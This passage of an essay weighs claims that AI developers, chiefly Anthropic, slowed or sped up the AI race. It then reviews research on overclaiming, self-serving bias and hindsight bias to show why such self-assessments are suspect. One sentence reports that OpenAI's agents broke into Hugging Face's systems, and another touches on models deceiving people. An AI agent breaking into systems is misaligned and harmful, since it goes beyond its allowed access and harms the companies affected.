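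### Slower or safer because of us

Amodei (2026) published his second essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, he states a counterfactual more plainly than most company leaders have, writing that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that it could lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

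He calls the mechanism a Race to the Top, in which a careful company publishes its safety techniques, attracts good staff and customers, and so pushes its competitors to behave better. As evidence, he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few candidates do, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

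This is better evidence than most because it describes steps that other people could check. Recruiters at rival companies know what candidates told them, and dated policies would show whether anything changed. But the only account comes from Amodei, who hears from people who have just accepted a job with him. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that recruits may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which gives the other company an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters. He thinks the effect is usually good anyway.

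Amodei's other example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which commits the company to stricter security as its models become more dangerous. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic published the first such policy and that the other companies followed within a few months. Publication dates can confirm the order, but not whether the others copied Anthropic or were already writing their own policies.

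He also described the four years since he left OpenAI as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. It would be a poor experiment, because Holland's method of comparing treated and untreated units assumes that treating one doesn't affect the other, and the purpose of the Race to the Top is for Anthropic to change what OpenAI does. If Anthropic made OpenAI safer, comparing the two companies would understate Anthropic's benefits. If Anthropic made OpenAI hurry, Anthropic would look more careful than OpenAI partly because of its own effect on OpenAI.

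Even if the Race to the Top works, Anthropic's effect on overall risk also depends on how much risk it adds by speeding up the race. Suppose the company's example lowers the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If Anthropic also speeds up the race, and the lost time adds more than one percentage point, the company has raised the risk overall. Amodei gives no figure for either effect, and he concludes that "our track record validates the overall strategy".

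Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing both to build superintelligence and to set a good example, and that it draws other companies into both races. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also argues that a company could set the example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

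A commenter on *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* doubted that Anthropic had given away much of its research. For example, it had not leaked much about reasoning models until OpenAI and DeepSeek had exposed that line of work. The commenter thought Anthropic was more likely to speed up its competitors by putting pressure on them. If OpenAI has only one or two real competitors at the frontier, each of them gives it a strong reason to release products with less safety testing. Karnofsky and his commenter had the same disagreement about the number of serious competitors in 2023.

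The starting date also matters, because a founder who starts the comparison in 2021 leaves out the years in which he may have had the most influence. "If we didn't exist" removes the company that Amodei and his colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020, but not their earlier work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some critics think that work sped up AI more than anything Anthropic has done. One of them guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and gives much of the credit to the people who later started Anthropic. That guess is about a release shift, and at a pass-through of 10%, a few years would become a few months.

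### The Claude that came second

Anthropic's strongest claim to have slowed the race is that it had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back. Amodei has said that this probably gained the world a few months. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the new technology was and partly because it was unsure whether it wanted to "kick off a race". He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

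The six months are the delay to Claude's release. Holding Claude back could delay the race only by the time between the day Claude might have come out and 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT started the race anyway. If Anthropic could have released Claude at the beginning of September, for instance, it delayed the race by three months, which fits Amodei's "a few months". That would have delayed transformative AI by three months only if each month of delay to the race delayed transformative AI by a full month.

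This also assumes that Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. OpenAI's own staff didn't expect ChatGPT to become so popular, so it's hard to be confident about how popular an unreleased product would have been. One forum participant considered it possible that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone had seen a demonstration of Claude. If so, Anthropic sped up the race by building Claude, even though its decision not to release Claude slowed the race.

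Amodei told this story in March 2025, when the effects of ChatGPT's release were well known. It makes Anthropic look principled, and it explains why the company had a working chatbot but didn't release it before ChatGPT. A memo from the summer of 2022 with fear of a race among the reasons would be much stronger evidence. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether that fear decided the matter or was a minor consideration that got more emphasis in hindsight because it made a better story.

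Like Anthropic, Google had chatbots before ChatGPT and kept them from the public, and Hinton credits it with behaving "fairly responsibly". But he also mentions Google's search business, which is a selfish reason to wait. Both companies delayed the race by waiting, whatever their reasons, so a judge who counts Anthropic's delay should count Google's too.

### Is it better to release early?

The usual argument for early release is that several small jumps are safer than one large one. If companies had put off building large language models for several years, chips would have kept improving. The first company to build such a model could then have gone straight to a very capable system, leaving researchers and governments little time to react. People who make this argument often accept that early releases bring advanced AI closer, but they think slower progress in the final stage is worth it.

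This argument is weaker because chips don't improve at a fixed rate. The boom that followed ChatGPT also raised investment in AI chips, so some of the hardware that would supposedly have been waiting exists only because of the early release. The argument still holds if holding back the models would have slowed chips less than it slowed models, but nobody knows whether it would have.

Early release can also teach developers something. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a few minutes after explaining why Anthropic had held Claude back, Amodei said that a company doesn't truly know what its models can do until it has deployed them to a million people. The two remarks are compatible, since he could think that people learn from a release but that the harm from the race it starts outweighs the value of what they learn.

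In his September 2026 essay, he also argued that the pause people proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because there was so little to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

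Suppose, for illustration, that models worth studying arrive in 2025 and dangerous ones in 2028. A one-year pause in 2023 would move these dates to 2026 and 2029, so researchers would still have three years between them. If the industry instead paused for a year in 2026, only the dangerous models would be delayed, and researchers would have four years.

This is a serious argument, but it leaves out work that needs time regardless of how capable the models are. Legislators need time to pass laws and companies need time to improve their computer security, and some of that work could have started before 2025. Researchers could also have studied early models' behaviour, such as Sydney's aggression in February 2023. If slowing down in 2023 would have gained little, it follows that speeding up then did little harm, a conclusion that suits Anthropic because it entered the market that year and competed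 in it for the next three. Amodei reached his view in 2026, when he could see how the models had developed.

In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" around new levels of capability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said this after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He assumes that the leading companies can change how fast AI develops, which is hard to reconcile with the view that if one developer holds back, another will always go ahead.

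### "Being ahead also accelerates the field"

Amodei concedes in his November essay that, although the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension and has made many mistakes.

Amodei's admission helps Anthropic's critics, and we usually trust people more when they admit something that makes them look bad. But the admission also reminds investors that Anthropic is ahead. Amodei doesn't say how much the company has accelerated the field or which mistakes he has in mind. Both sides of the 2023 argument could accept his sentence, because it is true whether Anthropic brought transformative AI forward by two days or by five months.

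Some OpenAI employees have been blunter about the industry as a whole. Axios reported that Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed a petition for slower development and compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. "To survive, we must ..." he wrote. Gao had less reason than Altman to flatter OpenAI, but he did not say what the company had contributed to the race either.

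### Promises to slow down

AI developers' statements in 2026 are mostly about the future, and some can be checked. In February, Anthropic rewrote its promise to delay models that might cause a catastrophe. It would now hold such a model back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which took the quotation from Axios. Fudan University's summary of a report on pausing AI gives the usual argument for such conditions, which is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its competitors and doesn't achieve its wider safety aims.

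The claim that "if we don't release it, somebody else will" is Hinton's excuse applied to a future decision, so it is a prediction. When a company holds back a model, anyone can check the prediction by seeing how long its rivals take to release something as good.

In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a post quoted by Tech Trenches' critical newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker*. If he is right, Anthropic still had part of its lead after about four months, so nobody else had released an equally good model by then, and holding Mythos back delayed public access to a model that good. But how much it delayed transformative AI depends partly on whether Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos in their own work during those months.

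In his September essay, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that if this gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and researchers used the time well, the risk would fall greatly. He did not predict that his plan would gain that much time, though the sentence is easy to misread as an estimate.

Altman replied that he agreed, and OpenAI adopted the first step of the plan, which gives outside evaluators the same access to a company's systems that employees have. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk did not outline any policy, that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development. Musk gave up nothing and committed to nothing by replying,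 so his reply is weak evidence of what he believes. Altman's promise is stronger evidence because outsiders can see whether OpenAI keeps it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

In November, Anthropic announced a six-week training delay. The writer at Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify it, because nobody outside the company had seen the original November start date or will see the training start in January.

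The one useful dated record is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before the essay. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay training a new model "for more than a month". It listed this among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company can get into legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, so even the critic at Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. The prospectus was meant to protect the company from angry shareholders and the essay to persuade the public and Congress, yet both describe the delay as a real disadvantage. But both come from Anthropic, and an outsider can't work out the original schedule from either.

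The six-week pause in training may also set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than a hundred other employees. If those transfers last, they could slow the company down more than the pause does.

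Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches says this suggests investors didn't see the delay as a cost, but also says that the company was being added to a major stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. Nobody can know what the price would have been without the essay.

Anthropic is responding to people who don't trust its account by giving evaluators access, and Amodei writes that the evaluators have begun work. Mowshowitz welcomes this but reports that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

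The most measurable promise in the November essay is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous stage.

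On that assumption we can add up the waiting:

| Waiting period | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 12 weeks |
| 60 days (lower end of the proposed law) | About 12 months |
| 90 days (upper end of the proposed law) | About 18 months |

These totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. So the law Amodei proposes might gain close to his "extra year or two". Anthropic's own rule could gain three months at best, and less for the world as a whole if its competitors don't wait.

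Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, thinks even the larger figure is too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

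## Do people judge their own influence in their own favour?

Most people who have estimated an AI company's effect on the race work for such a company, used to work for one, or campaign about them. Nobody knows the true effects, so nobody can measure how far this distorts their estimates. But psychologists and economists have measured similar distortions in judgments they could check, such as percentages that should add up to 100 or predictions of a judge's ruling.

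### Claiming more than 100%

John Lennon said he wrote about 70% of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", while Paul McCartney put his own share at 80%. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, uses the song to introduce overclaiming, in which the shares of joint work that people claim add up to more than 100%.

In 1979 the psychologists Ross and Sicoly published one of the first studies of overclaiming. They asked married people how much they contributed to household activities such as shopping, child care and financial decisions. According to Schroeder, the shares the two spouses claimed added up to 103% on average. Spouses were just as likely to overestimate their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, so wanting to look good doesn't fully explain the result. A simpler explanation is that people recall their own acts more easily, since they are present every time they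 wash the dishes but not every time their spouse does.

Later studies found larger totals. In *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (2006), Caruso, Epley and Bazerman asked people who had written psychology articles together what percentage of the work each had done. In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley predicted that overclaiming would grow with group size, because a bigger group leaves more of other people's work to overlook. They found this in two field studies and two experiments.

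| Group | Total of the shares people claimed |
|---|---|
| Married couples | 103% |
| Articles with three to six authors | 140% |
| MBA study groups of eight or more | Over 140% |
| Handgrip teams of three | 104% |
| Handgrip teams of six | 114% |
| Small groups that people remembered | 141% |
| Large groups that people remembered | 171% |

The handgrip contest is the best of these tests. Researchers randomly put 339 visitors to a Chicago museum into teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip that counted squeezes as often as possible for a minute, then estimated what percentage of the team's squeezes were theirs. Few people's self-esteem depends on how well they do this. In teams of six whose members thought only about their own squeezes, the estimates added up to 123% on average, or 20.5% per member, compared with an equal share of 16.7%.

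The experiment on remembered groups is weaker evidence. The researchers asked 1,962 people online to recall a group they had belonged to, and people may be more likely to recall groups in which they did a lot. The highest total in this experiment, 236%, came from members of large groups who estimated only their own share.

People overclaim less when they first think about other people's work. In the study groups, just listing the other members' names reduced overclaiming, even though students didn't give anyone a percentage. Schroeder also describes experiments in which people overclaimed less when they thought of their collaborators as individuals instead of "the rest of the group". This matters for AI because people judging their own influence will often compare themselves with "the rest of the field", which contains thousands of people whose work they never saw. Having a manager in the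 group seems to increase overclaiming. The shares claimed in groups of three workers added up to about 110%, compared with 120% in groups of two workers and a manager.

Even so, the highest total Schroeder reports is about 261%, for articles with six authors, in a reanalysis that had to estimate the first authors' claims. That exaggerates the true total about 2.6 times, and the most careful experiment found much less. The midpoints of Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of about five, so overclaiming of this size couldn't explain the whole difference. A share of the work is also different from a counterfactual effect. Someone who did 20% of the work on a product may have brought its release forward by a year, or not at all if a colleague could have done the same work that week.

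### Two readings of one file

Spouses remember different things, so they have different evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which both sides had the same evidence. People read about a lawsuit while playing either the plaintiff or the defendant, then predicted how much a real judge who had read the same file had awarded. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as the defendants'.

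Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, repeated the exercise with 98 MBA students. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and both sides read the same 27 pages. The judge had awarded $30,560. Students earned a reward for predicting the award accurately, so they had no reason to bluff when guessing. Each pair then had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. The outcome affected their grades.

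Before predicting the award, about half the students listed the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

When students did not list weaknesses, the gap between the two sides was more than two thirds of the actual award. When they did, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 49 pairs. Based on the standard errors, listing weaknesses probably reduced the gap by between $3,000 and $31,000. Individual students who had listed weaknesses still disagreed with their opponents, often by a lot, but the plaintiff no longer usually gave the higher figure.

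Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. A 27-page file contains evidence that helps each side, and each side gives more weight to the evidence in its favour. The evidence about ChatGPT leaves at least as much room for selective evaluation. In 2023 funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold while total private investment in AI fell, and people can easily persuade themselves that the figure that suits them is the important one.

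Telling people about the bias didn't help. Babcock and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, students who had learned about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), found the same attitude in surveys of students and airport travellers, who rated themselves as less subject to various biases than other people. So when researchers say they have considered their conflict of interest and corrected for it, that shouldn't reassure us much. Karnofsky's disclosure of his wife's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI was useful to his readers, but it may not have made his judgment more accurate.

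Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced people, such as trial lawyers and those who negotiate teachers' contracts, may have the bias as well as students. They suspect that it would take many disappointing verdicts to persuade someone that their own judgment was at fault, since they could always blame the judge. The founder of an AI company never gets comparable feedback on how much the company shifted AI's arrival.

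### When your choice probably won't matter

Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer of Enron, went to prison after helping to hide losses at the American company, which went bankrupt in 2001. He later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Hinton made the same argument about his research on neural networks and called it an excuse.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people act when this excuse is available. Their subjects in the first experiment were 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Those who decided alone could either take €10 and have a healthy mouse killed, or take nothing and save it. Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice. Each member who chose the money got €10, but all eight mice died if even one member chose it. (A laboratory would otherwise have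 killed all these mice, as the students learned afterwards.)

Among people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, where every mouse died. If being in a group made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. The researchers ran a similar experiment in which people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Among those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one person keeping the money cancelled the group's whole €120 donation. No group donated anything. When the same groups played again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. Both experiments come from one team in one city, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

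For most people in these groups, it was true that somebody else would have done it anyway. In the charity experiment 41.7% of the group members chose to donate, so the probability that all seven of a person's companions would donate was

0.417⁷ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

People thought they were much more likely than this to be decisive. Falk and colleagues also asked 87 uninvolved observers to estimate the same probability, and paid them for accuracy. If the group members had been talking themselves into an excuse, they should have given lower estimates than the observers. The group members' average was about the same, if anything slightly higher. Falk and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs were not mainly self-serving, and people seem to have used an excuse that was already available rather than made one up.

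However, an average can hide distortions that cancel out. People who took the money may have understated their chance of being decisive, while those who gave it up may have overstated the chance that their sacrifice would achieve something. In the mouse experiment, people who thought they were less likely to be decisive did take the money more often. Falk and colleagues interpret this as beliefs driving choices, but people stated their beliefs just after choosing, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choices.

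An AI developer who says that rivals would have done the same may therefore be both honest and right. But this excuse can be true of each member of a group even when the group as a whole caused the outcome. Suppose that three of the eight take the money. None of them is decisive, because the other two would have killed the mice anyway, so their counterfactual effects add up to zero, although together they killed eight mice. In the same way, if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would each have started a race without the other two, then each had little effect on whether there was a race, even though together they caused it.

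### Credit and blame

Memory leads people to overstate their part in both good and bad things, as spouses did when judging their share of the shopping and the arguments. People also read ambiguous evidence wishfully, so they claim more influence when they could get credit and less when they could be blamed. The two biases therefore reinforce each other for credit and partly cancel for blame.

Suppose a founder's company brought transformative AI forward by four weeks, memory inflates the founder's estimate by 20%, and wishful thinking multiplies or divides it by 1.5. The founder would then estimate 4 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 7.2 weeks when thinking of the speedup as an achievement, but 4 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 3.2 weeks when thinking of it as a danger to the world. These numbers are made up, but they show how one honest person can give two very different answers about the same event.

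Speeding up AI can bring credit or blame, depending on the audience and the speaker's own opinions. Investors may admire a company that moved the whole field forward, while a legislator who fears AI may want to restrain that company. People who think AI will cure diseases and should come sooner have reason to exaggerate how much they sped it up. To predict the direction of a speaker's bias, we need to know whether the speaker thinks faster AI is good.

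Bénabou, Tirole and Falk analyse theoretically how people produce and pass on moral arguments that justify their actions, for instance by playing down the harm to others. One company's excuse can also be useful to its competitors, who could repeat "If we don't, someone less careful will" word for word.

Self-assessments can go wrong because people have inaccurate beliefs or because they have a reason to exaggerate, as Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023) point out about teamwork. A reason to exaggerate can also lead to inaccurate beliefs, because it is easier to persuade others of something you believe. A founder may tell recruits and investors the same flattering story for years, and a founder who believes it doesn't hesitate or have to remember to tell a different version in private. So we can't infer that a claim is accurate from the speaker's sincerity.

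Sincerely believing in one's own case can also cost money. In the lawsuit experiment, the two negotiators' predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* that the more biased two negotiators were about what was fair, the longer their strike lasted, although it cost both sides money. If these people had only been pretending, they could have stopped when it became costly.

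### Questions to ask about a claim

One check is whether the speaker takes credit for the same work elsewhere. If a founder tells recruits that the company transformed the field but tells critics that others would have done everything it did, the founder should reconcile the two claims. Both can be true, since a company might change how safely AI develops without changing how fast. Hinton does well on this test because he played down both his effect on AI's arrival and his share of the credit. Amodei does less well because he stresses how early he and his colleagues saw that models would keep improving with scale but hasn't estimated how much this sped up AI.

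The date of the claim matters too. A claim made before anyone had considered the decision can't be an excuse for it. But a company that already wants to release a model has a reason to say that its rivals are about to release one, so even a claim made before the release can be an excuse prepared in advance. The best evidence would be a claim made before the speaker had taken a side, or by someone who opposed the decision. If an employee who opposed releasing ChatGPT had written in October 2022 that Google was two months behind, that would be stronger evidence than the same sentence from a manager who wanted to launch.

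We can also ask whether a claim goes against the speaker's interest. Christiano's correction about variances did, because it answered his own objection to his opponent's estimate. But speakers often have mixed interests, as Amodei did when he conceded that being ahead accelerates the field.

Finally, readers can ask whether the speaker would accept the same argument from a rival. Amodei called DeepSeek's model "just another data point" on a curve of falling costs. If he wouldn't accept that as a complete description of Claude's effect on the race, he should explain what makes DeepSeek different. Swapping the names, like listing the weaknesses in your own case, makes you look for objections you would otherwise have missed.

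Someone can pass all these tests and still be guessing. When Christiano estimated his own effect, he admitted that he had done more than almost anyone to accelerate AI, but his estimate is still, as he said, a wild guess.

### Critics have motives too

People who campaign for limits on AI companies have a reason to say that those companies sped up AI a lot. If one decision can bring transformative AI forward by five months, campaigning over the next one seems worthwhile. A company's rivals may want regulators to focus on it instead of them. Former employees may want to justify leaving or to draw attention to their warnings, though some still own shares and so have a reason to protect the company. Researchers who predicted that a technology would speed up the race, as Habryka did with RLHF, would like to have been right.

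People who want AI to go slowly and safely can still be biased. Students in the MBA experiment were given their roles at random, so being a plaintiff was enough to change how a student read the file. Babcock and colleagues also describe a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students at each university counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did.

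Critics can also be too suspicious. For *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment* (1999), Kruger and Gilovich asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for things they had done together, and to guess how others would divide it. Participants tended to overestimate how biased others would be. Someone who assumes that every AI executive understates the company's effect to escape blame may be making the same mistake.

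### How much should a motive count?

The judge in the lawsuit experiment awarded $30,560 out of a possible $100,000. A defendant who predicted $30,000 would have been almost exactly right, despite having a motive to favour a low figure. A motive makes a statement weaker evidence because the speaker would probably have made it whether or not it was true.

The likelihood ratio measures how weak. It is the probability that someone would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. By Bayes' rule,

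new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose you think a company is equally likely to have sped up AI a little or a lot, and the company then says it sped up AI only a little. If it would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. The probability that the statement is true rises from 50% to 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%.

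The company's denial is very weak evidence that its effect was small. To conclude from the denial that the effect was large, you would have to think that companies deny having a large effect more often when they had one. This could be true if companies that had a small effect didn't bother to answer. If the company would deny it 30% of the time when the effect was small and 80% of the time when it was large, a denial would lower the probability of a small effect from 50% to 27%. But you would need evidence that companies with a small effect stay quiet, and a motive to deny a large effect isn't evidence of that.

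An admission is more informative than a denial. In the original example, the company issues no denial in 10% of cases where its effect was small and 20% of cases where it was large. If it doesn't deny having sped up AI, the probability of a small effect falls from 50% to 33%, whereas a denial raises it by only three points.

Many denials add up only if they are independent. Ten independent denials, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the probability that the denial is true from 50% to 76%. Ten employees of one company who own its shares and have heard the same story at meetings are not independent, so their denials count for closer to one independent denial than ten.

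The same arithmetic applies to a critic who would accuse the company of speeding up AI 90% of the time when it had and 80% of the time when it hadn't. If you hear both the company's denial and the critic's accusation, the two ratios cancel and the probability that the company sped up AI returns to 50%. To learn more, you need their reasons. You can check some of those without trusting anyone, such as Karnofsky's arithmetic about moving every step forward by three months, which is correct regardless of what shares his wife owns.

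## Does knowing what happened make it look inevitable?

People with nothing to gain can still misjudge what would have happened without a decision, because they know what happened after it. Anyone estimating the effect of ChatGPT now knows that it became hugely popular and that Google and Microsoft rushed to compete. It is hard to work out how likely any of this looked in October 2022, and harder to say how likely it would have been if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back.

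### The war in Nepal

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing the outcome of an event changes people's judgment of how likely it was. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they knew little about. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students then gave a probability to each of four possible endings (Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original article).

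One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one, so three of these groups read something false. These are the average answers of 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem:

| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
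| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but students who believed in another ending also rated that ending as more likely. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and in every one students gave an ending a higher probability when they had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, so the rise for the war in Nepal was one of the larger ones. Students rarely thought the ending they had read was inevitable, and only 2.1% of them gave it a probability of 100%.

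The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a group of Hebrew-speaking students, those who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Giving an outcome a higher probability after learning that it happened can be reasonable. If the Gurkhas won, they were probably stronger than they looked, and a sensible reader should take that into account. Fischhoff recognised this, so in a second experiment he asked students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without it. Their answers could be checked, at least on average, against those of students who hadn't been told an ending. Those who had read an ending still put its probability 9.2 points too high.

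In a third experiment, students also failed to ignore an ending they knew when guessing how students elsewhere had answered without knowing it. Their guesses for that ending were 8.7 points higher than those of students who didn't know an ending.

People's memories of their own predictions shift in the same direction. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. Someone could honestly misremember what they expected from ChatGPT in the same way.

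### How strong is the bias, and can people avoid it?

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome then rates it as more likely than about 65% of the people who don't know it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier combined 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. The usual formula for two groups of equal size converts this to standard deviations:

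2 × 0.17 / √(1 − 0.17²) ≈ 0.35

So the two results are close, although one of them sounds much weaker.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people in 2021, while attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Two failures count for little against the dozens of studies in each meta-analysis, but they are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact numbers.

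Fischhoff calculated that telling people how an event turned out roughly doubled the odds they gave that outcome. Someone who would have given it a 30% chance beforehand (odds of 3 to 7) would then give it about 46%. A bias of that size can't make an uncertain outcome look inevitable. The bias could be larger for AI, since people who have followed the field for years have had time to build a coherent story, and Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that better stories produce more of the bias. It could also be smaller, because Guilbault and colleagues found weaker effects for real events than for trivia questions. We therefore can't correct for the bias by taking a fixed amount, such as ten points, off everyone's estimate.

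Experts don't seem to be reliably better at avoiding hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs note that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less hindsight bias, but that the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Individual studies are also mixed. In *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias* (2016), people read an essay about baseball and then tried to answer questions as if they hadn't read it. The more they knew about baseball, the worse they did. But in *Domain Knowledge and Hindsight Bias among Poker Players*, players who rated themselves as more expert showed less bias. An AI researcher may remember better than an outsider what people believed in 2022, but can also think of more reasons why events had to go as they did.

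Asking people to ignore what they know doesn't help much. It lowered the average shift in Fischhoff's experiments from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about having people explain how things could have turned out differently. They describe an experiment in which physicians learned a patient's diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason for each of the competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, though still some.

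Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives. People who have to find ten usually struggle, and may conclude from the struggle that the alternatives were far-fetched.

Some of the bias may also come from how people understand the question. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) asked people for a probability in hindsight, and the same people gave lower probabilities when they were then asked to judge from the earlier point of view. So it is worth asking an AI researcher separately "How likely does this seem now?" and "How likely would you have said it was in October 2022?", though the second answer will probably still be too high.

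### "It had to happen" and "I knew it would"

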